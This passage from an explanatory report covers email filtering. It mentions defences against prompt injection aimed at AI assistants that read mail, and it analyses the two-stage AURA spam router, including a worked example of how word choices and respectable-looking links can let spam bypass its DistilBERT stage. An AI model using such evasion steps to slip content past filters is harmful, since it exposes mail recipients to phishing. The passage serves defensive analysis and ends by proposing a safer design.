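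Removing these characters before any model reads the text defends against both uses of them. Microsoft also has software read the message from an image of it, so that the filter works from what a person would see. This stops the sender from showing the filter one text and the reader another, but it can't help against an instruction in plain sight. Since July 2026, Microsoft has also treated a detected injection as strong evidence of phishing and quarantined the email (Office 365 IT Pros, *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections*, 2026), which prevents an AI assistant from reading it.

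### Sending only doubtful mail to a costlier filter

Running a large model on every incoming message is slow and expensive, which is why Litvak left out the largest models. A cheap filter can reduce the cost by deciding the easy cases and passing on the rest. Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026) built such a system in *AURA*. Its second stage is a fine-tuned DistilBERT, but the same routing would work with a prompted model.

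The first stage looks only at the links in an email. A random forest uses features such as their length, their unusual symbols and an embedding of the whole address to estimate p, the probability of spam. The router then computes the uncertainty of that estimate:

U = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

U is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. If U is at least 0.5, or if the email contains no links, DistilBERT processes the text. Otherwise the first stage alone determines the outcome, blocking the email if p is above 0.8 and delivering it if p is below 0.2. The 0.8 and 0.2 limits have no effect, because U is below 0.5 only when p is below about 0.11 or above about 0.89.

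Berjawi and colleagues tested the system on mail from its training sources and on two other collections, which combine phishing or spam from 2015 to 2025 with legitimate Enron mail. The scores are F1, averaged over spam and legitimate mail.

| | Familiar sources | Newer phishing | Newer spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | 0.549 | 0.459 | 0.334 |
| Text only | 0.950 | 0.918 | 0.909 |
| Both stages | 0.986 | 0.950 | 0.944 |
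| Share of mail sent to second stage | – | 77% | 45% |

The study gives no processing times or prices. If the second stage accounts for nearly all the processing time and expense, the routing reduces both by about 23% on the phishing collection and 55% on the spam collection.

The score of 0.334 is almost exactly what a filter would get by giving every email in an evenly divided collection the same label. This could be because few of the old Enron emails contain links and the link classifier treats emails without links as spam. If so, much of the gain from combining the stages could come from the rule that sends emails without links to DistilBERT. That rule might help less with current legitimate mail, which contains many links.

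Berjawi and colleagues did not test the system under attack, but they point out its weak spot. A sender whose links look harmless enough can get an email delivered before DistilBERT reads a word of it. The share of spam that gets through is

missed = share delivered by stage one + share passed on · share of those missed by stage two

An attacker who brings the first term close to 1 makes the second stage irrelevant, however expressive it is. This requires getting p below 0.11, which is harder than getting it below 0.5. With the toy filter as the first stage, the log-odds would have to fall below −2.09 instead of 0. Adding "meeting" and "report" to "refinance free" gives −0.51, so that message would still go to the second stage. Also adding "restructure" and replacing "free" with "complimentary" gives −2.30, which is low enough to avoid it.

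At this stage, the appearance of the links matters against AURA, not the wording of the email. Real campaigns already use links that look respectable. Scholten and Filar describe a phishing email whose link began at a Google address and redirected from there, and the emails in Microsoft's case linked through a well-known marketing service. Whether such links would bring p below 0.11 is untested.

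Harmless-looking links help the sender even if the email reaches DistilBERT. The system averages p with DistilBERT's estimate of the probability that the text is spam, and blocks the email if the result is at least 0.5, so DistilBERT's estimate has to be at least 1 − p. If p is 0.15, the estimate has to be at least 0.85.

A safer design would let the first stage block mail but never deliver it. Every spam message would then have to get past both filters. But the language model would have to read all the legitimate mail, and when spam is rare, that is most of the work the routing was meant to save.
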